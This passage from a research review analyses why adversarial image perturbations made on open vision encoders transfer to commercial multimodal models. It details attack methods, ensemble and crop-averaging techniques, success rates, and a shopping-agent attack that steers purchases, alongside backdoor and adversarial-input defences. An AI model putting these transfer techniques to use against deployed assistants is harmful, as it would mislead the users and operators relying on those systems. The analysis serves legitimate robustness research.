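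The PMI argument may not cover perturbed images. It derives the encoder's optimum from the data, and the loss constrains an encoder only on images that occur in the data. Gupta and colleagues' theorem for different datasets therefore holds "almost everywhere", meaning that it allows exceptions with probability zero. Photographs with carefully optimised noise have a probability very close to zero.

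The argument is even weaker when extended to perturbed images. A perturbed image of an armchair still looks like an armchair, so people would still caption it as one, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with those captions would stay high. An encoder at the optimum would represent it as it did the original. If the surrogate were such an encoder, the attack would fail on it and there would be nothing to transfer. A successful attack therefore shows that the surrogate is far from the optimum near that image. For the attack to transfer, the target has to be wrong in a similar way, and convergence on an accurate model of the world doesn't explain why it would be.

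Of the three proposed causes of convergence, the bias towards simple solutions best supports this explanation of transfer. Tasks constrain an encoder only on the images they include, but a preference for simplicity also affects how it handles other images. If training leads two networks to nearly the same simple function, they will share its mistakes. This is probably the best version of the convergence explanation, but because it attributes transfer to shared mistakes, it is less distinct from the idea that encoders rely on the same fragile patterns.

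### Maps between separately trained encoders

The premise that encoders are nearly rotations of each other has fairly good support, at least on natural images. Gupta and colleagues tested three pairs of image-text models: OpenAI's original ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/32 trained on a public dataset; a larger CLIP model and SigLIP; and that larger CLIP model and FLAVA. For each pair, they subtracted each model's average embedding and found the rotation that best mapped one model's image embeddings onto the other's. On photographs of cats and dogs, this raised the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9.

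The rotation also generalised to new data. Fitting it on 10 to 15 pet breeds was enough for it to work on the rest, and a rotation fitted on pets worked on a dataset of everyday objects. Gupta and colleagues computed the rotation from images alone, but it also aligned the models' text embeddings. More flexible maps fitted the images better but aligned the text less well, which suggests that the rotation captures a real relationship between the models.

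The cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 probably overstate the match. After rotating an embedding, Gupta and colleagues added back the other model's average embedding, and a shared component raises the cosine between any two vectors. They report that this correction for averages mainly affects the cosines and has little effect on whether an image is assigned to the right class.

Zhao, Li and colleagues also report that perturbing an image towards another image transfers better than perturbing it towards a caption. Convergence alone would predict the opposite, because similarities between images and captions were much more consistent across versions of CLIP than similarities between images. Agreement between kernels therefore can't be the only factor in transfer.

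In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate between the embedding spaces of two text encoders without any matching pairs. This was harder than the problem Gupta and colleagues solved, because Gupta and colleagues could fit their rotation using both models' embeddings of the same images. Jha and colleagues used a million text snippets embedded by one encoder and a million different snippets embedded by the other. The training required translated vectors to be indistinguishable from real ones in the other space, to return to their starting point when translated back, and to keep their similarities to each other.

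Without paired examples, the method can use only the overall shapes of the two sets of embeddings, so it can work only if those shapes correspond. Jha and colleagues tested it on five text encoders by translating the embeddings of unseen texts and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other space was the same text. The nearest candidate was the correct text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the encoders. They conclude that a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds for text models, in which the common structure can be learned and used without matched examples.

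This is impressive evidence of shared structure, but it bears only indirectly on image attacks. The translation network is nonlinear, so its success doesn't imply that pairs of inputs have the same cosine similarity in both spaces. Results were also much worse for CLIP, the only model in the comparison that attackers of vision systems use. Translating between CLIP's text embeddings and those of the other encoders found the right text between 0% and 72% of the time, and at most 1% of the time in four of the ten cases. Koepke and colleagues note that researchers often cite both studies as evidence for convergence, although the results come from restricted settings.

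An attack moves an image from one part of the embedding space to another, so it may be more relevant to ask whether encoders share directions. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this for 25 vision transformers and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They standardised the embeddings, fitted one rotation per pair of models, and compared the direction from one image to another in the two models. For vision models, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. For directions between concepts, such as from the average dog to the average cat, it was 0.73, or about 43 degrees. Networks with random weights scored near zero.

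This difference between concepts and individual images fits the results on commercial models rather well. M-Attack-V2 transfers themes better than details, as one would expect if encoders agree more on the directions between broad concepts than on those between particular pictures. The fit is only suggestive, though, because Shang and colleagues measured directions between real photographs and didn't test whether a perturbation moves images in the same direction in two models.

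They also found that embeddings can be split into a part that is aligned across models and a part that is specific to each one. This could explain why AttackVLM fails on current commercial models even if their representations converge. A perturbation computed on a single encoder can raise the cosine similarity by changing the model-specific part, which has no effect on the target model. An attack would transfer only if something forced it to change the shared part. If this is right, convergence makes transfer possible, but whether it happens depends on how the attacker searches for the perturbation.

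Further training can also make an encoder lose shared directions. When Shang and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten more passes on a standard classification dataset, the agreement between its deep layers and the original model's fell from 1.0 to 0.72. So even a commercial encoder that started as a public one might no longer match it closely.

### Who has linked convergence to attacks

Few papers connect converging representations to the transfer of attacks, and most of those do so in passing. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on watermarks, attacks and defences, discusses the connection briefly in an appendix on future directions. It argues that adversarial examples should transfer more readily if representations converge. It proves that transferable attacks arise only for computationally hard tasks, and suggests that models may converge and share failures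 because they are solving increasingly hard problems. It leaves making this precise to future work.

*Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024) relies on the link between converging representations and transfer to build a detector. The method finds a direction in one model's embedding space that distinguishes adversarial inputs from ordinary ones, then assumes, citing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the direction is also useful in a second model. Because the two embedding spaces differ, it converts the direction with a linear map learned without any adversarial inputs to the second model. The method therefore assumes that convergence on natural images extends to perturbed ones, which is the weak step in the argument.

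Gupta (a different Gupta), Schaeffer and colleagues make the case most firmly in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They argue that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' geometries align. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls this alignment "the deciding mechanism". They focus mainly on image jailbreaks, and their experiments only partly test whether alignment predicts transfer.

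The same hypothesis has inspired a defence that relies on encoders representing manipulated images differently. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) reason that if independent encoders produce compatible embeddings of ordinary images, an incompatible embedding is a sign of tampering. They train a network to predict whether one encoder's embedding of an image is compatible with the embeddings from several trusted encoders. Their main target is backdoors, where someone has altered an encoder so that it produces the wrong embedding for any image containing a certain pattern. The trusted encoders don't have the alteration, so they should still embed the image correctly.

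Chen and colleagues also apply the method to adversarial images, but the reasoning is less secure there. Every encoder receives the same adversarial perturbation because it is in the image. If the perturbation shifted the image's representation in the same way in every encoder, as the convergence explanation of transfer requires, the encoders would still agree and the detector would find nothing. Encoders that converge on ordinary photographs could either agree or disagree on adversarial images.

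## The case that shared training methods and fragile features explain the transfer

A rival explanation to convergence is that attacks transfer because encoders rely on the same fragile features. Photographs contain faint patterns that help a network predict what they show, and networks trained in similar ways on similar photographs come to rely on the same patterns. An attacker who alters these patterns can mislead all of the networks, even if they have little else in common.

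### Fragile patterns in the data

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks respond to adversarial perturbations because they have learned real patterns in the data. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial images as an aberration caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

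They define a feature as any function $f$ that gives each image a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robust* if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

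A **non-robust feature** is useful but not robust.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. In this example, cat pictures are 2 levels brighter than average at certain scattered positions and 2 levels darker at the rest, and dog pictures are the reverse. Flipping the sign at the darker positions and averaging all the numbers gives about +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. If each number also varies randomly by about 50 levels, the average varies by only $50/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.9. Its sign therefore identifies the animal about 99% of the time, although nobody could see the pattern. But an attacker who can change each number by 4 levels can turn +2 into −2, and the picture will still look like a cat.

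Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain such features by training new networks on images that seemed to have the wrong labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each photograph until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version, the new class depended only on the old one, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". They then tested the new networks on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

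When the perturbed images were each labelled with a random new class, a network trained on them got 63% of the test right, compared with 95% for training on the original data. The perturbations could have let through a little visible information about the new class. When every image of an original class was given the same new class, a network that learned from the visible content would call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on those images still got 44% right, where guessing would get 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

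If adversarial attacks exploit fragile features of the training images, we should expect them to transfer, since any network trained on similar photographs can learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on perturbed images made with one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often misled the architectures that had learned most from the perturbed images.

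Not every adversarial image exploits fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment in which perturbations designed not to transfer were useless for training a classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial images that don't directly use features of the data. AttackVLM's failure on commercial models could mean that it mostly finds bugs specific to its single surrogate.

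### Transfer within and across training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the training method matters a great deal, whereas this account implies that it shouldn't matter much because the fragile patterns belong to the data. (This is a different Li from the one behind M-Attack.) They compared four methods: supervised training on labels, contrastive training that matches two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise, as diffusion models do.

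In one experiment, they adjusted random noise until a trained network treated it as a particular CIFAR-10 photograph. They then trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary photographs. The table gives the new networks' accuracy in per cent; guessing would again score 10%.

| Method of the network that shaped the noise | New network: supervised | Contrastive | Hidden patches | Diffusion |
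|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 19 | 60 | 10 | 14 |
| Hidden patches | 12 | 22 | 22 | 15 |
| Diffusion | 14 | 14 | 18 | 31 |

A contrastive network learned a lot from another contrastive network's fragile features, but other types of network learned very little from them. The middle row is less clear, since a contrastive network learned as much from those features as a network of the type they came from did. Fragile features from supervised networks also lost most of their usefulness for other types of network. With the least suitable method, training on them gave 31% of the accuracy of training on ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features.

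Attacks followed the same pattern. Untargeted perturbations transferred well among three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network, even though both were ResNets. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

These results count against any version of convergence that ignores the training objective. All four methods produce embeddings that let a linear classifier recognise objects, so the networks must capture much of the same information about ordinary photographs. If this shared information were enough for attacks to transfer, changing the method while keeping the data should have made little difference. The results are compatible with the narrower claim that encoders converge when they share an objective.

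These experiments are limited evidence because the networks were small and trained on a small dataset, and Huh and colleagues would expect such networks to have converged the least. Part of the gap also comes from what the attacker optimises. Perturbations that Li and colleagues computed to raise the contrastive training loss reduced classification accuracy only from 79% to 70%, while perturbations that pushed the image's embedding away from its original position reduced it to 33%. The attacks on multimodal models also target the embedding directly, so they may transfer between training methods more easily than attacks on a training loss.

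Architecture sometimes matters at least as much as the training method. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a supervised ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. With their best loss function, the attacks succeeded 15% to 78% of the time on other convolutional networks but only 4% of the time on ViT, a transformer also trained on labels. On CLIP, which differs from the surrogate in both architecture and objective, the rate was 0.4%. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), which compares 69 ImageNet models, also found that changing the architecture affects transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings. So if fragile features explain transfer, it probably depends on the whole recipe, including the type of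 network, and not just on the loss.

### What happens with newer encoders

There is some evidence that attacks lose strength between CLIP and its successors. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, perturbed product pictures so that a shopping agent told to buy the cheaper of two items would choose the more expensive one. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder, but only 52% with EVA-CLIP-8B, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT-6B. Qian and Kang call this a preliminary probe.

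The direction of the result fits the training explanation, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The 82% is the same figure as for the paper's white-box attack, so the comparison seems to be between attacking a known model and transferring to an unknown one. Some loss is normal in such a transfer, whatever the encoders have in common. The success rates on the other three encoders are also weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that chose at random between two items would pick the expensive one half the time. Random noise in the picture led the agent to the wrong item only 7% of the time, though, so the perturbation did more than add noise. The three encoders also differ from CLIP in size, training data and other respects, and the gaps between them are small. If the probe used all 200 scenarios of the main benchmark, each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points.

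*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer failure of transfer. It used the vision encoders of two large open multimodal models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, as surrogates. The untargeted attack pushed the features of all the image's patches away from their original values. The paper then scored each model's captions with CIDEr, which measures how well they match captions written by people. Lower scores in the table mean a more successful attack.

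| Surrogate | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.7 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| Encoder from mPLUG-Owl2 | 114.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Encoder from Qwen-VL | 119.4 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

(LLaVA-1.5 contains CLIP ViT-L/14, so the 3.7 isn't a transfer result. It also comes from a budget of 8, while the other attacks used 16. The sets of images differ slightly between rows, which is why one score is higher than with no attack.)

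Each attack ruined the captions of the model that contained the surrogate and hardly affected the others. Mei and colleagues suggest that training inside a multimodal model makes an encoder too specialised to be a good surrogate. That may be true, but ordinary CLIP did only slightly better against mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, so the problem seems to be the mismatch between the encoders, in both directions, and not just the adapted ones. Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones, which makes their failure here striking. However, each perturbation came from a single encoder, and UnivIntruder's results show how much a better search can improve transfer.

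Mei and colleagues also plotted patch features from the three encoders with t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Each encoder's features formed a separate cluster, which Mei and colleagues took as evidence of a severe shift in the features. This is weak evidence, because an encoder's features and an exactly rotated copy of them could also form separate clusters.

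### Slightly robust surrogates

*Adversarial training* makes a network more robust by training it on perturbed images with the correct labels, which teaches it to rely less on fragile patterns. If different encoders had only those patterns in common, attacks made on a robust surrogate should transfer less well.

Springer and colleagues found that attacks transfer much better from slightly robust surrogates. They compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different sizes. The success rate on CLIP rose from 0.4% with the standard surrogate to 27% with one trained against perturbations of length 1, and the rate on ViT rose from 4% to 36%. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than one level out of 255, so these surrogates were only slightly robust. The best surrogate for convolutional targets was even less robust.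 Success declined as robustness increased beyond these levels.

Springer and colleagues explain this by examining how the attack changes the target's internal representations. They perturbed photographs so that the surrogate's internal representation of each one matched that of a different photograph, then measured how closely the two matched in the target. Standard surrogates mostly produced poor matches, even when the attack changed the predicted class. Slightly robust surrogates produced better matches in every target. Springer and colleagues infer that standard networks each rely on a somewhat different mixture of fragile features, while a slightly robust network relies on features that all of them share. A very robust network ignores too many of the fragile features that its targets still use.

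The same thing happens with CLIP as the surrogate. Mei and colleagues repeated their attack using FARE, a CLIP encoder with added adversarial training. This lowered the caption score of mPLUG-Owl2 by 33% and that of Qwen-VL by 27%, compared with 6% and 5% when the surrogate was ordinary CLIP. So these models do share something with CLIP that an attack can exploit, but attacks made using ordinary CLIP fail to exploit it.

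Robust networks also resemble one another more than non-robust ones do. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones et al., 2022) showed this with *image inversion*, which changes one image until a network represents it like a second image. This is essentially the transfer attack with no limit on how much the image can change, so comparing networks on inverted images tests whether they respond to the same features, and not just whether they represent photographs similarly. The average similarity between architectures was 0.67 on ordinary photographs, according to *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, a blog post about the work. It was much lower on inverted images, but it rose as the networks became more robust.

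A later replication, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), supports part of this. It used four similarity scores and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity between networks increased with robustness on all three datasets. On ordinary images, it clearly did so only for networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Robust networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often, although retraining the final classification layer brought the predictions closer together. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that networks are universal only partially and in specific settings.

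The result for inverted images, which matters more for transfer, has held up. It complicates the explanation from fragile features, because the features that let an attack transfer between very different networks seem to be sturdier than those to which a single standard network is most sensitive. This is closer to what supporters of convergence would expect, since sturdier features tend to have more to do with the visible content. But slight robustness helps transfer most, which suggests that some fairly fragile features are still needed.

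### Encoders with a common ancestor

The simplest explanation for the transfer is that some targets contain a public encoder or a descendant of one. Developers of open models often disclose this. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use CLIP ViT-L/14, and Qwen-VL's encoder began as a larger CLIP model. Attacking CLIP is then a white-box attack on part of the target, which can succeed without any convergence between separately trained networks. With a perturbation budget of only 4, Mei and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's caption score from 115.5 to 7.1. Attacking the summary embedding instead of the patch features still reduced the score to 25.5.

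The encoders of the commercial models in the M-Attack-V2 tests are secret, but they are unlikely to be unmodified copies of an encoder that AttackVLM used as its surrogate. AttackVLM should do well against a model containing such a copy, and it succeeded at most 5% of the time against these models.

It is harder to rule out that a commercial encoder is a modified descendant of a public one, since further training can weaken the resemblance. Attacks transfer poorly from CLIP ViT-L/14 to Qwen-VL, whose encoder comes from a different member of the CLIP family, so belonging to the same family isn't enough for high transfer. A commercial encoder might instead share only training data with public ones, such as large public collections of captioned images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, that could be enough for them to learn the same fragile patterns. Checking any of this would require knowing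 what the companies trained on.

### Are shared fragile features a form of convergence?

A supporter of convergence could accept most of this evidence and reply that sharing fragile features is a kind of convergence. Non-robust features are real statistical regularities in the data, and Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge because they capture such regularities. Standard similarity scores would barely register these features. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the faint patterns and the visible shape both indicate a cat, so two networks can agree that it shows a cat even if they rely on different features.

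Two networks can appear nearly identical when compared on ordinary images and still differ in which images they treat as the same. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary images, their similarity measured by CKA was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then started from noise and searched for images that the first network represented almost exactly like given photographs. They used CKA again to compare how the second network represented the photographs and their counterparts. The score would be 1 if the second network also treated each pair as the same, but it was about 0.6, and it stayed about 0.6 when the two networks swapped roles. For two adversarially trained networks it was about 0.94, even though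 their CKA on ordinary images was slightly lower than that of the standard pair.

But this result also makes the reply less convincing, because standard networks agree less on the part of the representation that ordinary scores miss. Even two networks with the same data, architecture and training method differed substantially there, and encoders from different companies presumably differ more. These encoders may still share enough for a well-designed attack to exploit, as the results with robust surrogates suggest.

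If this reply is right, convergence reflects the training method more than the world, because the networks share faint patterns that one method picks up and another ignores. Convergence on a model of reality should happen however networks are trained. Attacking a highly capable encoder trained in an unfamiliar way would therefore help distinguish the two views. Attacks computed on CLIP should still work on it if convergence on reality explains the transfer, but should mostly fail if shared training does. The experiments that changed the training method favour the shared-training explanation, but they used networks far weaker than the encoders in question.

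## The case that ensembles and better optimisation explain the transfer

A third explanation is that the transfer comes mostly from the attacker's method. A perturbation computed on one encoder mostly exploits peculiarities of that encoder, which other models don't share. Attacks on commercial models began to work once researchers filtered out these peculiarities by attacking several surrogates at once and averaging over many versions of the image. On this view, the encoders needn't be very similar, and if they were, one surrogate would work about as well as four.

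### Different methods on the same surrogates

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the surrogates fixed and change only the method. Li and colleagues, who introduced M-Attack, compared matching whole images with matching random crops. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on commercial models. They interpret this as overfitting, with some of the similarity coming from quirks of the surrogates that the commercial models lack.

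Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with the same five surrogates and perturbation budget as a rival attack, MPCAttack. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 74% of the time and MPCAttack 48%. The rates were 62% and 38% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and 81% and 49% on GPT-6 Luna. Both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time on the Claude, Gemini and Grok models.

The gap is even larger in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. With the same three CLIP surrogates, M-Attack succeeded on 36% of images on average and the paper's own O-Attack on 77%. The judge's threshold was 0.5, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the GPT-6 models. O-Attack randomly switches off parts of each surrogate as it runs, and it penalises perturbations that score well on some surrogates and badly on others. Without the random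 switching, O-Attack's success rate on six of the models fell from 81% to 71%.

But O-Attack also extracts more information from each surrogate by using several late layers and the text encoder. Without the text, its success rate fell to 64%, so filtering out peculiarities accounts for only part of the gain. The benefit from text may even support convergence, because different versions of CLIP agree more about how well images match captions than about how similar images are to each other.

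### Averaging over crops

Zhao and colleagues explain M-Attack-V2's advantage in terms of the *gradient*, which measures how strongly the similarity score responds to each pixel. M-Attack computes the gradient on a different random crop at each step. The cosine between gradients from successive crops was close to zero, even though the crops overlap heavily. A vision transformer divides the image into a fixed grid of patches, and a small shift of the image changes what falls in each patch, so the gradient depends a great deal on where the grid falls.

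M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step, which raises the cosine between successive gradients to about 0.2. It also matches the photograph to a few pictures similar to the intended one, so the attack depends less on the details of a single picture. With the same surrogates, removing both components cut the success rate from 58% to 32% on Luna and from 68% to 49% on Astra.

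The full method's rate on Luna differs by 18 points between this test and the main one, so a drop of 26 points is good but not overwhelming evidence. Removing only the crop averaging lowered the rates by 14 and 11 points, which could be partly chance. The comparison with MPCAttack is more convincing, because the gap was at least 24 points on all three OpenAI models.

### Adding surrogates

Adding a second surrogate can greatly improve transfer. Qian and Kang tested how well their attack on shopping agents transferred to GPT-4o, which saw a screenshot and had to say where to click. Perturbations computed on one open multimodal model made GPT-4o choose the expensive item 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Attacking both models together raised this to 41%. A third surrogate raised it to 43% and a fourth to 45%, but with 200 scenarios, increases this small could be due to chance.

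Qian and Kang used whole multimodal models as surrogates, as did Schaeffer and colleagues in their jailbreak experiments, where even eight surrogates produced no transfer. Unlike those jailbreaks, Qian and Kang's attack also moves the encoder's embedding of the product towards those of cheap goods, which may matter.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used many more surrogates. They looked for a single pattern that would make CLIP encoders misread any image it was added to. The attack is untargeted, and they measured success as the percentage by which the pattern reduced a model's normal score. The table gives the average result on classification for nine CLIP encoders that weren't among the surrogates, and the results for two multimodal models on captioning everyday photographs.

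| Surrogates available | Nine CLIP encoders | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 19 | 9 |
| 16 | 69 | 45 | 21 |
| 32 | 74 | 53 | 24 |
| 64 | 76 | 64 | 30 |

The gains level off on the CLIP encoders but not on BLIP-2 or LLaVA. The larger pools also contain different encoders, including some big ones trained on very large datasets, so the number of surrogates isn't the only thing that changes.

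When the attack had a pool of 16 surrogates, using one per step worked nearly as well as using all 16 at every step. This makes sense if the benefit comes from averaging, because the steps add up to a single pattern and the surrogates' peculiarities can cancel out over the whole run.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, propose a formula for the effect of the number of surrogates $T$:

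$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target model and the intended content. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The formula fitted targeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers with between 1 and 64 surrogates. Liu and colleagues saw the same trend on commercial models with up to 12 CLIP surrogates. (*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also found that larger ensembles work better on classifiers, but its attack uses feedback from the target, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.)

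The formula can't hold indefinitely, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues' own theory predicts diminishing returns, because the gap between an ensemble's loss and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The theory assumes that the surrogates and the target are independent draws from the same population of models, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true of their classifiers.

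They also found that averaging the surrogates' gradients works poorly in large ensembles, because the gradients conflict so much that the average shrinks towards zero and the attack stalls. Methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree avoid this, and only these methods followed the formula. If the classifiers had converged on the same function, their gradients would reinforce each other, so the conflict is evidence that they had not converged, at least in the ways that matter to an attacker.

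### A simple model of shared and private gradients

A simple model shows how an ensemble can help even if encoders have little in common. It is an illustration and isn't fitted to any of these experiments. Suppose the gradient of each encoder $i$ has length 1 and consists of a part shared by all encoders and a private remainder:

$$g_i = \sqrt{s}\,u + \sqrt{1-s}\,v_i$$

Here $u$ is the shared direction and $v_i$ is the private one. All of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $s$ is the fraction of each gradient's squared length that lies along $u$, and it is also the cosine between any two encoders' gradients.

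The attacker averages the gradients of $m$ surrogates. The shared part survives intact, while the private parts point in different directions and partly cancel. The squared length of the average is $s + (1-s)/m$. Its inner product with the target's gradient is $s$, because only the shared parts overlap. The cosine between the two is therefore

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/m}}$$

For small changes, the target's similarity score rises in proportion to this cosine. The table gives its value for different amounts of sharing.

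| Shared portion $s$ | 1 surrogate | 4 surrogates | 16 surrogates | 64 surrogates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With $s = 0.1$, four surrogates push the target about 1.75 times as far as one does. Adding more surrogates can raise the effect only to $\sqrt{s}$, or about 0.32, because they contain no information about the target's private part. When encoders are nearly identical, as in the last row, extra surrogates add little. The large benefit attackers get from ensembles therefore suggests that the shared part of a single encoder's gradient is small.

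When $s = 0.1$, the cosine rises by a similar amount each time the number of surrogates doubles, up to about 16, then levels off. The rise roughly resembles Liu and colleagues' formula, and the levelling off roughly resembles X-Transfer's results on CLIP encoders. The comparison is loose because it sets cosines against success rates. An attack may fail until the image's embedding has moved far enough to change the answer, so a modest increase in the cosine could cause a large jump in the success rate. That might be why a second surrogate helped Qian and Kang so much.

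The first row matters most for the dispute with the convergence explanation. Averaging across surrogates helps only if the encoders have something in common, however many surrogates the attacker uses. The optimisation account therefore needs some similarity between encoders, which could come from convergence or from shared training. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that encoders are already so alike that any perturbation should transfer.

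Averaging over crops fits into the same picture. If a gradient depends heavily on where the patch grid falls, much of it is noise that no other encoder will share. Averaging removes some of that noise and so raises $s$ for the gradient that the attacker actually uses. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can go. If single-crop gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ and their deviations from the mean have average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

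$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging over more crops shrinks the first term but not the second. Even a perfect average gives only that encoder's mean gradient, which can still contain peculiarities that other encoders don't share.

### Which surrogates work

The model's assumption that all encoders share the same direction is too simple. CLIP models may share directions that other kinds of encoder lack, and averaging over CLIP models would preserve these. Adding another CLIP model to the ensemble should then help less than adding a different kind of encoder.

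Some evidence suggests that the makeup of an ensemble affects how well attacks transfer. Adding a fourth CLIP surrogate raised O-Attack's average success rate on six commercial models by only 0.8 points. Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and a small multimodal model, InternVL3-1B, to M-Attack-V2's four CLIP surrogates, which raised success rates on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. However, the attacks and targets differed, and O-Attack had less room for improvement.

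Zhao and colleagues also compared pairs of surrogates on older commercial models. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes the full set of four surrogates for comparison.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91 | 5 | 81 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96 | 16 | 91 |
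| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Four CLIP encoders, mixed patch sizes | 99 | 67 | 97 |

The Claude column is hard to explain by optimisation alone. Every row has at least two surrogates, yet the success rate ranges from 5% to 70%, and the pair with 32-pixel patches does as well as the full set of four. Claude 3.7 presumably shares something with those two encoders but not with the others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found a similar dependence with a single surrogate, where its attack succeeded 55% of the time with a CLIP encoder matched to the target's and 20% with DINOv2.

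The DINOv2 pair's success on GPT-4o counts against the idea that transfer requires a shared training objective. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so if GPT-4o's encoder learned from captions, as most encoders in multimodal models do, the perturbations transferred between quite different training methods. The targets here are also much more capable than the small networks in the experiments where changing the method blocked transfer. The result fits the convergence hypothesis, but it comes from one pair of surrogates, and GPT-4o's descriptions covered all the keywords for only 15% of the images.

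Perturbations become more recognisable as ensembles grow. Liu and colleagues found that adding classifiers made them look more like the intended object, which suggests that averaging leaves patterns connected to visible content. Huang and colleagues' patterns also became clearer with more surrogates, and many resembled buildings, but CLIP encoders associated them with unrelated things, such as cheese. People may therefore be able to see part of what encoders share but interpret it differently.

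### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could measure $s$ directly as the cosine between two open encoders' gradients for the same photograph and target image. If convergence drives transfer, $s$ should increase as encoders get larger and more capable, and the advantage of four surrogates over one should shrink. If method matters most, $s$ should stay low and a single surrogate should remain much worse than an ensemble. They would have to keep the number of crops and the rest of the procedure fixed, because better averaging also raises $s$.

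AttackVLM can't serve as the single-surrogate attack in such a test because it succeeds so rarely on commercial models that a moderate increase in $s$ might not show up in its results. M-Attack-V2 with one surrogate would be a better choice, tested on open targets whose encoders have known sizes.

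## Do vision encoders grow more alike as they scale?

Today's vision encoders could be similar because networks are converging on one model of the world or because they share training methods. Convergence should make larger and better encoders more alike than small ones, but size should matter much less if the similarity comes from shared training methods. This is hard to test because some common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common.

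### Why wider embeddings look more alike

Suppose two unrelated encoders each turn $n$ images into embeddings of $d$ random numbers. Their similarity ought to be 0, but each coordinate in one encoder will correlate slightly, by chance, with each coordinate in the other. CKA squares all $d^2$ of these correlations before adding them up, so they can't cancel out.

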